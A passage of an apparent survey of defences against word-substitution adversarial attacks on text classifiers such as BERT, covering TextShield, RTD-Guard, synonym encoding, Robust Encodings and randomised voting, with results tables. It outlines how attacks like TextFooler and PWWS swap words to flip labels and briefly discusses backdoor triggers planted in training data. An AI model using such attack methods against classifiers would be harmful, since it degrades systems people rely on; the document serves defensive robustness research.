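Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *TextShield*, also rewrite only flagged texts, but they choose the words to replace in a different way. TextShield measures how strongly each word influences the classifier's current answer. If F_y(X) is the probability of the predicted label y for text X, the importance of word i is

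R_i = |∂F_y(X) / ∂w_i|,

where w_i is the word's vector. The derivative gives the rate at which the probability changes as the vector changes, averaged over the vector's components. The idea is that an attacker gains most by altering influential words, so the altered words should stand out on this measure.

The detector computes importance by this method and three related ones. Each method assigns a number to every token, a separate small LSTM processes each sequence of numbers, and a final layer combines the four results to classify the text as attacked or ordinary. Shen and colleagues trained the detector on 2,000 successful attacks per category and an equal number of ordinary texts. They left the attack being tested out of the training data, but two of their four main attacks are versions of the genetic attack, so a detector tested on one had been trained on the other.

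If the detector flags a text, a corrector replaces every word for which

R_i > β(R_max − R_min) + R_min.

With the best setting, β = 0.4, a word becomes a suspect if its importance lies more than 40% of the way from the lowest value in the text to the highest. (The paper's discussion describes low values of β as selecting few words, but under its formula they select more.) The replacement is the suspect's most frequent synonym. When Shen and colleagues made their corrector select rare words as suspects instead, as FGWS does, accuracy on attacked texts fell by 7 to 11 points. Selecting nouns and verbs lowered it by 6 to 7 points.

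With BERT as the target, TextFooler reduced accuracy on IMDb to 28.0% and TextShield raised it to 86.5%. On AG's News the figures were 45.5% and 89.5%, and on Yahoo! Answers 10.0% and 64.5%. Accuracy on unattacked IMDb reviews fell from 92.3% to 88.3%, so the detector did not fully protect ordinary texts. Oddly, TextShield did slightly better on IMDb reviews altered by the other three attacks (88.4% to 90.5%) than on unattacked ones. One set of reviews may have been harder to classify than the other, so small differences between these figures mean little.

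Importance is an imperfect guide to altered words. After a successful attack, the derivative measures each word's influence on the wrong label. In an unaltered review, it picks out the words that carry the sentiment. *RTD-Guard* reports a test of GradMask, an earlier detector that masks the most important words and checks how the classifier's confidence changes. GradMask's F1 score dropped as it masked more words, mainly because it hid the core of unaltered texts and raised false alarms. TextShield avoids part of this problem by substituting synonyms and leaving unflagged texts unchanged.

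### Replaced-token detection and RTD-Guard

DISP and TextShield both need attacked texts for training, and TextShield also needs access to the classifier's internals. RTD-Guard, from March 2026, needs neither, because it uses a model that was already trained to spot replaced words for another purpose.

That model is the discriminator from *ELECTRA* (2020), which introduced replaced-token detection as a way to train language models on unlabelled text. A masked language model, called the generator, fills randomly masked positions, typically 15% of the text, with plausible guesses. The discriminator then labels every token in the result as original or replaced. If the generator guesses the original token, that token counts as original. After training, developers discard the generator and keep the discriminator.

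ELECTRA's discriminator performs the same task as DISP's, with the same kind of loss, but DISP learns from simulated attacks, while ELECTRA learns from words that a language model predicts. These words usually fit their context fairly well, so ELECTRA's discriminator trains on subtle misfits.

Researchers had already used ELECTRA against backdoor attacks, in which an attacker plants trigger words in the training data. *BFClass* (2021) used ELECTRA's discriminator to find likely triggers. *Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution* (2023) treated a text as poisoned only if ELECTRA marked at least one token as replaced. This prevented some false alarms from another detector but let some poisoned texts through.

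RTD-Guard does not have to decide whether any particular token is a replacement. It works as follows:

1. The ELECTRA discriminator gives each token a probability of being a replacement.
2. RTD-Guard masks the five tokens with the highest probabilities, however low these are.
3. The target classifier processes the text before and after masking. If c is the label it predicts for the original input, the score is S = (f(x)_c − f(x′)_c)², where x′ is the masked text.
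4. RTD-Guard flags the input if S exceeds 0.09, which corresponds to a change in confidence of 0.3.

In one of the paper's examples, an attack replaced eleven words in a news item about an Olympic cyclist. "Gold medal" became "gold decorating", and "Wednesday" became "Domingos". BERT's label changed from sports to science and technology, with a confidence of 0.63. The defence's five masks covered fewer than half of the replacements and left "decorating" and "bicycles" in place, but BERT's label returned to sports, with a confidence of 0.98. Its confidence in the wrong label had therefore fallen by at least 0.61, which gave a score of at least 0.37, well above the threshold.

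| | DISP | TextShield | RTD-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on attacked texts | Simulated alterations | Successful attacks | None |
| Access to the classifier | Label | Gradients | Probabilities, from two queries |
| Treatment of suspects | Word predicted from context | Most frequent synonym | Mask |
| Result | New label | Flag and new label | Flag |
| Main datasets | SST-2, IMDb | IMDb, AG's News, Yahoo! Answers | IMDb, AG's News, Yelp |

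*RTD-Guard* tested detectors on BERT classifiers under four attacks: TextFooler; PWWS; BAE, which takes its substitutes from a masked language model; and TF-adj, a version of TextFooler with stricter limits on grammar and fluency. The six rival detectors were FGWS; GradMask; WDR, which deletes each word in turn; MLE and RDE, which look for unusual internal features in the classifier; and a score based on how predictable the text is to GPT-2. The table gives the percentage of attacked texts that each detector caught at a false positive rate of 10%.

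| Dataset | Attack | RTD-Guard | FGWS | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News | TextFooler | 97.5 | 82.4 | 96.5 (WDR) |
| AG's News | PWWS | 98.1 | 91.0 | 94.2 (WDR) |
| AG's News | BAE | 98.1 | 65.0 | 91.4 (WDR) |
| AG's News | TF-adj | 100 | 64.1 | 99.0 (GradMask) |
| IMDb | TextFooler | 98.5 | 84.6 | 97.6 (WDR) |
| IMDb | PWWS | 98.1 | 88.2 | 92.5 (WDR) |
| IMDb | BAE | 98.0 | 62.1 | 95.9 (WDR) |
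| IMDb | TF-adj | 96.3 | 72.6 | 98.7 (RDE) |
| Yelp | TextFooler | 99.1 | 84.7 | 98.8 (GradMask) |
| Yelp | PWWS | 97.6 | 88.9 | 94.8 (GradMask) |
| Yelp | BAE | 98.9 | 62.4 | 96.7 (GradMask) |
| Yelp | TF-adj | 100 | 79.7 | 100 (WDR, GradMask) |

RTD-Guard's largest advantage over FGWS is against BAE and TF-adj. BAE chooses substitutes that a language model considers likely, so fewer of them are rare. These substitutes also closely resemble the replacements ELECTRA was trained on. RTD-Guard's margins over the best competing method are smaller, often two or three points, but WDR needs a query for every word and GradMask needs gradients.

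RTD-Guard's tests did not include DISP, whose token-level scores are not comparable with these figures for whole texts. FGWS allows an indirect comparison. It beat DISP in most of Mozes and colleagues' tests but did worse than RTD-Guard in all twelve tests here, which suggests that RTD-Guard is a better detector than DISP. However, the two sets of tests used different classifiers and mostly different attacks, and RTD-Guard's tests did not measure restored accuracy, which DISP aims to improve.

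RTD-Guard's treatment of the suspected words hardly affects detection. On AG's News, the share of attacks caught changed by less than four percentage points whether it deleted the words, replaced them with an "unknown" marker or filled the gaps with a language model's guesses. Similarly, DISP gained little from using the true tokens under nearby-word substitution. The size of the discriminator matters somewhat more. The results above come from a version with 335 million parameters, and the share caught was up to seven points lower with a 14-million-parameter version.

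RTD-Guard needs a discriminator trained on the language of the incoming text, and it was tested only against static attacks. The test texts were fairly long, with a median of 44 words on AG's News and over 150 on the other two datasets. In a 17-word sentence from SST-2, five masks could hide almost a third of the text, and false alarms on unaltered sentences would probably be much more common.

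## Giving all synonyms of a word the same code

Synonym encoding replaces every word in a text, whether or not the text has been attacked, with a code that the word shares with its synonyms. It therefore doesn't have to pick out suspicious words, unlike FGWS, DISP and RTD-Guard, which an attack can get past when they miss one. Wang, Jin and colleagues introduced the Synonym Encoding Method (SEM) in *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding* (2019, final version 2021).

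### How SEM assigns codes

SEM takes its synonyms from counter-fitted vectors. A word's synonym set contains its k nearest neighbours, leaving out any at a Euclidean distance of δ or more. Wang and colleagues used k = 10 and δ = 0.5. SEM builds its codebook once, before training:

1. Sort the dictionary from the most to the least frequent word. No word has a code yet.
2. Go to the next word that lacks a code. If any word in its synonym set already has one, it takes the code of the nearest such word. Otherwise the word becomes its own code.
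3. Give the same code to every word in the synonym set that still lacks one. Return to step 2 until all words have codes.
4. Replace each word in the training texts with its code and train the classifier on the result in the usual way. Encode every incoming text with the same codebook.

Each code is the most frequent word in its cluster, so an encoded review still consists of English words and BERT can process it.

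### The guarantee and its limits

Let E(x) be the encoded form of text x, and f the classifier trained on encoded texts. Suppose an attacker turns x into x′, and every substitute has the same code as the word it replaces. Then E(x′) = E(x), so f(E(x′)) = f(E(x)), and the label cannot change. This holds for any classifier, any number of substitutions and any search method. If the classifier mislabels x, it gives x′ the same wrong label.

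The condition can fail even if the attacker uses SEM's own definition of a synonym. For example, suppose four words lie on a line, with L at 0, a at 0.4, b at 0.8 and R at 1.2, and δ is 0.5. L and R are the most frequent, so SEM visits them first. It gives L a new code and assigns the same code to a. R has no encoded neighbour within 0.5, so SEM gives it another new code, which it also assigns to b. But a and b are 0.4 apart, so they are synonyms too. An attacker who swaps one for the other changes the encoded text, and the guarantee no longer applies.

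A different order can instead merge words that are not synonyms. If SEM visits the words in the order L, a, b, R, it skips a, which already has L's code. It then gives b the same code as its synonym a, and gives that code to R as well. All four words now share a code, although L and R are 1.2 apart. Any set of clusters must either separate some synonyms or group some non-synonyms together, because a is a synonym of both L and b, but L and b are too far apart to be synonyms of each other.

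Giving all synonyms the same code is difficult in practice when a word has several meanings. Yang, Wang and He (2022), in *Robust Textual Embedding against Word-level Adversarial Attacks*, give the example of "substantial", which belongs to two groups of synonyms. SEM must assign it to one group, so the classifier gets no information about its relation to the other.

### Results under attack

Wang and colleagues drew 200 correctly classified texts per classifier from each of three datasets and attacked them with PWWS, the genetic attack and a simple greedy search. They ran each search against the defended classifier, so the attacks were adaptive in that respect. But all three attacks took their substitutes from counter-fitted vectors, which SEM also uses to build its clusters. PWWS normally uses WordNet, and an attacker with a different synonym source could find many more words outside the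 clusters.

They compared SEM with adversarial training and interval bound propagation (IBP). For adversarial training, they used PWWS to generate attacked texts equal in number to 10% of the training set. IBP calculates, layer by layer, the range of outputs that any allowed combination of substitutions could produce, and trains the network to give the right label even in the worst case. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

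| Dataset | Classifier | Attack | No defence | Adversarial training | IBP | SEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | CNN | None | 88.7 | 89.1 | 78.6 | 86.8 |
| IMDb | CNN | PWWS | 4.4 | 5.3 | 72.5 | 71.1 |
| IMDb | BERT | None | 92.3 | 92.5 | – | 89.5 |
| IMDb | BERT | PWWS | 40.7 | 52.2 | – | 89.3 |
| AG's News | CNN | None | 92.3 | 92.2 | 89.4 | 89.7 |
| AG's News | CNN | PWWS | 37.5 | 52.0 | 86.0 | 80.5 |
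| AG's News | BERT | None | 94.6 | 94.7 | – | 94.1 |
| AG's News | BERT | PWWS | 68.0 | 78.0 | – | 88.5 |
| Yahoo! Answers | CNN | None | 68.4 | 69.3 | 64.2 | 65.8 |
| Yahoo! Answers | CNN | PWWS | 10.3 | 12.5 | 61.0 | 52.6 |
| Yahoo! Answers | BERT | None | 77.7 | 76.5 | – | 76.2 |
| Yahoo! Answers | BERT | PWWS | 34.3 | 47.5 | – | 66.8 |

On IMDb, SEM raised BERT's accuracy under PWWS from 40.7% to 89.3%, but lowered its accuracy without an attack by 2.8 points. Accuracy was also 89.3% under the other two attacks, so the attackers found almost no swap that both changed the encoded text and affected BERT. Even with SEM, PWWS lowered the CNN's accuracy by about 16 points. SEM's codebook doesn't depend on the classifier, so mostly the same swaps should have been available against both models, and BERT was presumably less sensitive to them.

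IBP protected the CNN at least as well as SEM in most of these tests, but it reduced accuracy on unattacked IMDb reviews by 10 points, compared with 2 for SEM. It did much worse on the recurrent networks for Yahoo! Answers, and Wang and colleagues left it out of the BERT tests because its bounds become too loose for such a large model.

With 200 texts, an accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about 5.5 points, so the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance. Accuracy on 200 texts must also be a multiple of 0.5 points. The AG's News results under attack fit this, but 89.3% and 71.1% do not, so Wang and colleagues presumably rescaled some of the results.

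They also ran static attacks on AG's News. With SEM, accuracy under static PWWS was 87.0% for the CNN, 90.5% for the LSTM and 90.5% for BERT, compared with 80.5%, 86.5% and 88.5% under adaptive PWWS. Giving the attacker access to the defended system therefore lowered accuracy by only 2 to 6.5 points. On texts altered to fool the other classifiers, BERT was at least as accurate without SEM as with it in nearly every case.

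SEM did less well in 2022, when Yang, Wang and He, who had all worked on it, tested it as a baseline for a new method, using 1,000 texts per dataset. The table compares accuracy under PWWS in the two tests.

| Dataset | Classifier | Original test (%) | 2022 test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | CNN | 71.1 | 62.2 |
| IMDb | Bidirectional LSTM | 76.1 | 61.9 |
| IMDb | BERT | 89.3 | 72.3 |
| Yahoo! Answers | CNN | 52.6 | 53.8 |
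| Yahoo! Answers | Bidirectional LSTM | 57.2 | 57.0 |
| Yahoo! Answers | BERT | 66.8 | 64.6 |

Yang and colleagues attribute the lower results to larger synonym sets, with up to eight words per set compared with four in the original test. More substitutes give an attack more chances to replace a word with one from another cluster, especially in a long review. But larger sets don't easily explain why the results for Yahoo! Answers hardly changed. For BERT on IMDb, 72.3% is probably a better estimate of SEM's protection than 89.3%, because it comes from a larger sample and a stronger attack. It is still far above BERT's 16.6% without a defence.

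### Visiting order and cluster size

Wang and colleagues tested the effect of visiting order by sorting only the most frequent words and shuffling the rest. Shuffling the whole dictionary barely changed accuracy on ordinary text. Accuracy under attack was much lower, though still better than with adversarial training. BERT recovered most of the benefit when the 400 most frequent words were visited first, while the CNN and the recurrent networks needed about 5,000.

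The frequency gap that Mozes and colleagues measured probably explains this. When SEM visits a word before its neighbours have codes, it gives them all the same code as that word, so an attacker gains nothing by replacing the word with any of them. Sorting by frequency gives this protection to common words, which attacks tend to replace. The synonyms that end up with different codes are then mostly rarer words, like a and b in the example above.

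The distance limit δ sets how close two words must be to count as synonyms. At δ = 0, every word keeps its own code and SEM does nothing. On IMDb, accuracy under attack rose quickly with δ, peaked at 0.5 and then declined, which Wang and colleagues attributed to clusters mixing different meanings. Accuracy without an attack fell slightly as δ increased. The number of neighbours k mattered less. The CNN and the recurrent networks did best at k = 10, while BERT did about equally well at every value from 5 to 15. Since Wang and colleagues chose δ and k based on accuracy on IMdb under the same three attacks, the IMDb results may slightly overstate SEM's performance.

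### Does merging words destroy distinctions?

A classifier can't use a distinction that the encoding has removed. To address this objection, Wang and colleagues replaced 10% of the words in AG's News test texts with arbitrary words from the dictionary. An ordinary CNN lost only 2.4 points of accuracy. They concluded that classifiers tolerate this kind of interference.

The experiment is weak evidence for two reasons. First, random replacement changes only a few words in each text, whereas SEM removes the same distinctions from every text. Second, AG's News is a topic dataset. A report on a football match contains many words that mark it as sport, so losing one in ten hardly matters, but a film review may depend on a single adjective. *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks* (2021) calls a task highly sensitive if changing different parts of an input can easily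 change the correct label, and argues that tasks with low sensitivity can be solved by counting words without regard to their order. Results on such tasks are therefore little guide to how a method will perform on highly sensitive ones.

SEM's accuracy on unattacked reviews is better evidence, and it is fairly reassuring. BERT lost more accuracy on IMDb (2.8 points) than on AG's News (0.5) or Yahoo! Answers (1.5), but the CNN lost less on IMDb (1.9) than on the two topic datasets (2.6 each). Yang and colleagues also tested SEM on Yelp reviews with five possible ratings, where the classifier has to distinguish good from excellent. Accuracy fell by 2.0 to 2.9 points, about the same as on IMDb in their test. However, reviews usually express an opinion more than once, and neither study tested single sentences such as those in SST-2, where merging synonyms would probably do the most harm.

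Most of the words that SEM merges are not synonyms in the dictionary sense. In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) used WordNet to check the 30 nearest counter-fitted neighbours of words that TextFooler had replaced in AG's News. On average, 0.2 of the 30 were synonyms in the sense used in the sentence, 1.0 were synonyms in another sense, 1.6 were other forms of the same word, and 27.2 had none of these relationships. SEM's clusters should contain a higher proportion of synonyms, because SEM considers only 10 neighbours and imposes a distance limit. WordNet also omits many synonyms that a reader would accept. Chiang and Lee found no antonyms among the neighbours, which matters more for sentiment, because giving "good" the same code as "bad" would do far more damage than giving it the same code as "decent".

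When two words with different meanings share a code, the guarantee hurts the defender, because a writer can swap one for the other and change what the text says without changing the classifier's output. *Balanced Adversarial Training* (2022) found a similar problem with adversarial training on tasks that compare two sentences. As models became more robust to synonym swaps, they became more likely to keep the same answer when an antonym reversed the meaning.

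### Robust Encodings

SEM has no explicit measure of the trade-off between accuracy and protection. *Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) defines one for a related problem, misspellings. The attacker in that paper can make one typo in each word by inserting, deleting or changing a letter or swapping two adjacent letters, as long as the first and last letters stay the same. Even "the movie was miserable" has more than 430 million variants under these rules.

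Typing errors create the same conflict as synonyms. "Aut" could be a misspelling of "at" or of "aunt", so an encoding can protect both words fully only by giving them the same code. Jones and colleagues call the two competing aims stability and fidelity. For a set of clusters C, they define

Stab(C) = −Σ ρ(w) · |B(w)|,

Fid(C) = −Σ ρ(w) · ‖v(w) − μ(w)‖².

Here ρ(w) is the frequency of word w, and |B(w)| is the number of different codes that the word's permitted misspellings can receive. In the fidelity formula, v(w) is a vector with a 1 in the position for word w and 0 everywhere else, and μ(w) is the frequency-weighted average of these vectors over the word's cluster. Stability is highest when all misspellings of a word have the same code, while fidelity is highest when every word has its own code.

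Under the fidelity formula, merging a rare word with a common one causes little loss. For two words with frequencies p and q, the loss is 2pq / (p + q). Merging two words that each make up 1% of all text gives a loss of 0.01. If one of them makes up only 0.01%, the loss is about a fiftieth of that. During training, the classifier learns to treat the shared code like the common word, so the merge hurts classification only for the few texts that contain the rare word.

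The method starts with every word in its own cluster. It repeatedly merges the two clusters whose merger most improves γ · Fid + (1 − γ) · Stab, and stops when no merger helps. At γ = 0, two words end up in the same cluster if they share a misspelling or are linked by a chain of words that each share one with the next, much as L and R ended up together in SEM. At γ = 1, no words merge. As γ rose, BERT's accuracy on correctly spelt SST-2 sentences went up, but so did the gap between that accuracy and its accuracy under attack. Accuracy under attack rose at first and then fell. Jones and colleagues chose γ = 0.3.

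| System on SST-2 | Accuracy without errors (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 93.8 | 8.7 |
| BERT with a spelling corrector | 89.6 | 53.2 |
| BERT with Robust Encodings, γ = 0 | 80.6 | 80.1 |
| BERT with Robust Encodings, γ = 0.3 | 83.1 | 80.7 |

The figures under attack for the two encodings are exact worst cases, while those for the other systems come from a limited search, and a better search could lower them. Jones and colleagues could calculate the worst case because each sentence has few possible encodings. With γ = 0.3, 66% of SST-2 sentences had only one possible encoding, whatever errors the attacker made. For the rest, they ran the classifier on every possible encoding, except in the rare cases with more than 10,000, where they counted the attack as successful.

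The same calculation would work for SEM if the attacker's synonym set were fixed, and it would be more informative than the failure of three particular attacks. If 12 words in a text can each switch to one other code, there are 4,096 possible encodings, which is few enough to check them all. A long review might have 40 such words, which would give about a trillion encodings, too many to check one by one.

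Robust Encodings lowers BERT's accuracy by 10.7 points on correctly spelt SST-2 sentences, compared with a drop of 2.8 points for SEM on IMDb. The datasets differ, but the methods also merge different kinds of words. Robust Encodings merges words that share a misspelling, which usually have nothing else in common. SEM merges words that are close in a counter-fitted embedding space, which tend to have related meanings, so a classifier loses less accuracy when it can't tell them apart.

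### Codes that depend on context

SEM gives "recommend" the same code wherever it occurs. Chiang and Lee point out that in "I highly recommend it", the word's only true synonym in WordNet is "commend", while "urge" belongs to a different sense. An encoding that took the sentence into account could merge "recommend" with "commend" here and with "urge" elsewhere. Jones and colleagues suggested contextual encodings as future work and said that their framework would extend easily to synonyms.

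SEM's guarantee works because each word's code depends on that word alone. An encoding that also depended on the neighbouring words would be hard to make stable, because a single substitution could change the codes of several other words. The defender could then no longer check the words one at a time.

Greater precision might also weaken the defence. Chiang and Lee examined 26,600 substitutions that PWWS made in AG's News texts to attack BERT, and classed 20% as synonyms in the right sense and 75% as synonyms in a wrong one. A contextual encoding that merged only true synonyms would give most of these substitutes different codes from the words they replaced. SEM's crude clusters are more likely to give them the same code.

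Language models can be used to choose synonyms in context, but they sometimes suggest antonyms, a mistake that counter-fitting was meant to prevent. *Lexical Substitution is not Synonym Substitution* (2025) describes a method that gives the model the original sentence beside a copy with the target word masked. The model still produced antonyms in a considerable number of cases.

Later defences mostly still aim to treat synonyms alike, but without fixed codes. Wang and Wang (2020), in *Defense of Word-level Adversarial Attacks via Random Substitution Encoding*, train the classifier with an encoder that makes random substitutions. Yang and colleagues instead adjust the classifier's own word vectors by adding a penalty to the usual training loss. The penalty pulls each word towards its synonyms and pushes it away from randomly chosen words, up to a maximum distance. After training, the average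 distance from "substantial" was 0.0004 to one group of its synonyms, 3.85 to its other group and 6.69 to a group of unrelated words, so the classifier could still use the word's relationship to the second group.

When PWWS attacked BERT on IMDb reviews, the model's accuracy was 81.2% with this method and 72.3% with SEM. On unattacked reviews, it was 91.3% and 89.9% respectively. This method has no equivalent of SEM's guarantee, since the vectors of two synonyms are close but not identical. Yang and colleagues also tried training without pushing unrelated words apart. Accuracy on unattacked text then fell to its lowest level, which they attribute to words with several meanings drawing chains of other words together.

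*Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (Bouri and Saoud, 2025) compares SEM with a training method that limits how much small changes in the word vectors can affect a classifier's output. A CNN trained this way reached 76.3% on IMDb under PWWS, against 62.2% for SEM. The SEM figures are identical to those of Yang and colleagues, so they are not an independent test. The comparison also leaves out Yang and colleagues' own method, which had reached 81.1% with a CNN under the same attack.

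## Randomly replacing words and taking a vote

SEM fixes in advance which words count as the same. Xiaosen Wang and Kun He, who had both worked on SEM, later developed a defence with Yifeng Xiong that avoids this fixed choice, called Randomized Substitution and Vote (RS&V). It makes many copies of an incoming text, replaces words in each with random synonyms, and combines the classifier's answers. They published the final version in 2022.

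### Why random changes can undo an attack

Wang and colleagues describe an attack as a sequence of replacements in which each word influences the effect of the others. An attacker keeps a substitution because it helped in a text that already contained the earlier ones. If the substitutes depend on one another, changing a few of them may make the rest harmless, even if the defender doesn't know which words the attacker replaced.

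In a test on 1,000 AG's News texts, the classifier labelled about half of the attacked texts correctly again when 40% of the words were masked at random, and its accuracy on ordinary texts stayed above 90%. Replacing words with random synonyms worked better than masking them, probably because a synonym disrupts the attack while preserving more of the meaning.

The test shows that a successful attack is more fragile than an ordinary text, but this may have another cause. An attacked text usually lies just beyond the decision boundary, so almost any disturbance could push it back, even if each substitute word affected the classifier independently.

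A defender can also remove words without replacing them. Rusert and Srinivasan (2022), in *Don't sweat the small stuff, classify the rest*, made 100 copies of each text, kept a random 30% of the words in each, and took a majority vote of the classifier's labels for the copies. Under a static PWWS attack on AG's News, this raised a CNN's accuracy from 6.3% to 80.0% and BERT's from 38.5% to 70.5%. On unattacked texts, the CNN lost 3.7 points and BERT lost 5.1. BERT labelled 99.6% of these unattacked texts correctly without the defence, above its usual 94% to 95% on this dataset, so the sample was probably unusually easy.

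On IMDb, BERT's accuracy under PWWS was 78.0% when the copies consisted of random whole sentences, compared with 63.4% when they consisted of random words. Using sentences did not lower its accuracy on ordinary reviews. Whole sentences keep the context that BERT relies on. But news items have too few sentences for this, and the CNN reached only 15.7% on AG's News.

### How RS&V works

RS&V has three settings: the share s of very frequent words to leave alone, the share p of the other words to replace, and the number of copies k.

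1. Classify the incoming text X and call the predicted label y.
2. Exclude the most frequent words, as determined by s.
3. Choose a share p of the remaining words at random and replace each with a random member of its synonym set.
4. Repeat step 3 to produce k copies, X₁ to X_k, and classify each one.
5. Add up the logits for each category c over all the copies. The new label is y′ = argmax_c Σᵢ z_c(Xᵢ), where z_c is the logit for category c.
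6. Flag the text as attacked if y′ differs from y. The system can use y′ as the restored label.

*VoteTRANS* (Nguyen-Son, Hidano and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from AG's News that can illustrate the procedure. The original text mentions "a project to test wireless public transport", and a CNN classifies it as science and technology. PWWS changes "test" to "tryout" and "wireless" to "radiocommunication", and the CNN then classifies it as business. The table shows what RS&V might do with five copies. The copies and logits are invented, and the table omits the other two categories.

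| Copy | Science and technology | Business | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| plan to run wireless public transport | 3.1 | 0.9 | Science and technology |
| project to tryout radio public transport | 2.4 | 1.2 | Science and technology |
| task to test radiocommunication public transport | 1.0 | 1.6 | Business |
| project to run radiocommunication public transport | 1.1 | 1.5 | Business |
| plan to tryout tuner public transport | 1.3 | 1.5 | Business |
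| Sum | 8.9 | 6.7 | Science and technology |

The summed logits are highest for science and technology, so RS&V flags the text and restores the correct label. A simple count of labels would have given business, by three to two.

Few copies keep the whole attack. If each word has a 60% chance of being replaced, both of the attacker's words remain in 0.4², or 16%, of the copies. At 80%, both remain in 4%. If the attacker altered five words, all five remain in about 1% of the copies at the 60% rate and 0.03% at the 80% rate.

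RS&V also replaces many words that the attacker never touched, often with poor synonyms. These random replacements do less damage than an attacker's because they don't consistently push the classifier towards any one label, whereas an attacker selects every substitute for its effect on the classifier. In Mozes and colleagues' tests on IMDb, random replacement reduced RoBERTa's accuracy far less than PWWS did.

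### What voting adds

Suppose there are two categories and each copy of an attacked text independently has a 70% chance of getting the right label. The probability that more than half of k copies are right is

Σ C(k, j) · 0.7ʲ · 0.3ᵏ⁻ʲ, summed over all j greater than k/2,

where C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose j copies out of k. The table also shows what happens if each copy has only a 40% chance of being right.

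| Copies | Majority right, 70% per copy | Majority right, 40% per copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% |
| 5 | 84% | 32% |
| 11 | 92% | 25% |
| 25 | 98% | 15% |

The 98% overestimates accuracy over many texts. All copies of a text share its unreplaced words and draw on the same synonym sets, so the classifier tends to be right or wrong on them together. It labels some attacked texts correctly in nearly every copy and others in few. Suppose it is right on 90% of the copies for half the texts and 50% for the other half. The average is still 70%, but a majority vote over 25 copies is correct almost every time for the first half and only half the time for the second, so overall accuracy is 75%.

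More copies give a more reliable estimate of which label most copies would receive, but they can't help if that label is wrong. *Enhancing Transformation-based Defenses using a Distribution Classifier* (2019) reports a similar limit for voting over randomly altered copies of images. As the number of copies grew, accuracy stopped improving on ordinary images and hardly changed on attacked ones.

RS&V adds up the copies' logits, so a prediction made with high confidence counts for more than one made with low confidence. This helps against attacks that stop just past the decision boundary. In the romantic comedy example, the attack turned a logit gap of about 7 in favour of "positive" into one of 0.25 in favour of "negative". If only one of 25 copies regained the original gap and the others stayed as they were, the sum would still favour "positive" by about 1 (7 − 24 × 0.25), whereas a majority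 vote would choose "negative" by 24 to 1.

The same weighting can do harm if a bad random synonym makes one copy confidently wrong. An attacker who kept replacing words after the label changed, until the classifier was confident in the wrong label, would also remove much of the advantage.

If a classifier outputs only probabilities, summing their logarithms gives the same label as summing logits, because a category's log probability is its logit minus a number that is the same for every category in that copy. Summing the probabilities themselves can give a different label, because each copy can then add at most 1 to a category's total. In the example with one recovered copy, the summed probabilities would favour "negative".

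A vote discards information about the copies' outputs, such as how much they vary. The image study trained a second classifier on the distributions of outputs for ordinary images, and it recovered more attacked images than voting did, by 5.9 points on average. Rusert and Srinivasan tried something similar for text, with a small network that received the copies' probabilities in sorted order. When trained only on ordinary texts, it mostly did no better than a majority vote. When they also trained it on attacked texts, accuracy for a CNN on Yelp under TextFooler rose from 64.9% to 72.2%, but the defence then depended on knowing the attack.

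### Settings and the missing threshold

Wang and colleagues varied p, k and s separately. In their main tests, p was 60% or 80% and k was 25, so each text required 26 classifications, including the original. Raising p removes more of the attack but also changes ordinary texts more. The calculation above suggests that each additional copy helps less as k increases, while the computation required grows in proportion to k.

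The paper gives inconsistent values for s, the excluded share. It gives 2% in one place, but elsewhere 5% for IMDb and 2% for the other datasets. If these are shares of the vocabulary, which has about 65,000 words for IMDb, 2% would exclude about 1,300 words and 5% about 3,200. Anyone reproducing the IMDb results would have to try both values.

RS&V has no setting that directly controls how readily it raises an alarm, because it only checks whether two labels differ. With FGWS, a defender can raise γ until only 1% of ordinary texts cause alarms. In RS&V, changing p, k or s affects the number of false alarms, but it also changes the copies, and the defender has to measure the effect each time.

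Let D be the highest summed logit among the other categories minus the summed logit for the original label y. RS&V flags a text when D is above 0. A defender could easily raise this threshold to reduce false alarms, or make it negative to catch more attacks.

Comparing labels also means that a false alarm can improve the result. If the classifier mislabels an ordinary text and the vote corrects it, RS&V wrongly flags the text as attacked but gives it the right label.

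Nguyen-Son, Ung and colleagues (2022) object in *CHECKHARD* that RS&V's three settings are hard to optimise on held-out texts, whereas FGWS can tune its frequency threshold automatically. But Wang and colleagues found that RS&V detected attacks better than earlier detectors, and also tested it against an attacker who knew about the defence.

### Randomising the training as well

RS&V uses a classifier that has not been trained on randomly altered texts. Random Substitution Encoding (RSE), which Wang and Wang introduced two years earlier, trains the classifier on them. Each time a training text comes up, RSE picks a substitution rate between a minimum and a maximum and replaces that share of the words, chosen at random, with random synonyms. The altered text keeps its original label and replaces the original in that round of training. Over many rounds, RSE trains the classifier on many versions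 of each text without enlarging the training set.

RSE alters each new text in the same way and classifies the result. It makes only one altered copy and takes no vote, so its answer can vary if someone submits the same text twice.

Wang and Wang tested RSE on 1,000 texts from each dataset and set up adversarial training as in the SEM tests. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | Classifier | No attack, normal training | No attack, RSE | PWWS, normal training | PWWS, adversarial training | PWWS, RSE |
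|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | LSTM | 88.8 | 87.0 | 26.3 | 29.3 | 82.2 |
| IMDb | CNN | 87.6 | 87.8 | 13.5 | 10.5 | 81.2 |
| AG's News | LSTM | 90.5 | 92.9 | 63.0 | 72.8 | 84.2 |
| AG's News | CNN | 95.9 | 94.8 | 67.5 | 77.1 | 89.9 |
| Yahoo! Answers | LSTM | 72.5 | 72.1 | 29.1 | 39.3 | 64.3 |
| Yahoo! Answers | CNN | 71.2 | 70.1 | 28.8 | 26.8 | 62.6 |

RSE lost at most 1.8 points on ordinary texts here, even though it classified only one altered copy of each text. Training on such copies evidently makes each one more likely to get the right label, which reduces the need for a vote. The two methods could be combined by using a classifier trained with RSE for RS&V's vote.

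Wang and Wang also report higher accuracy for RSE than for SEM under PWWS in eight of nine comparisons. They copied SEM's figures from an early version of its paper, which gave 67.6% for a CNN on AG's News. The final version gives 80.5%, which cuts RSE's lead in that test from 22 points to 9.

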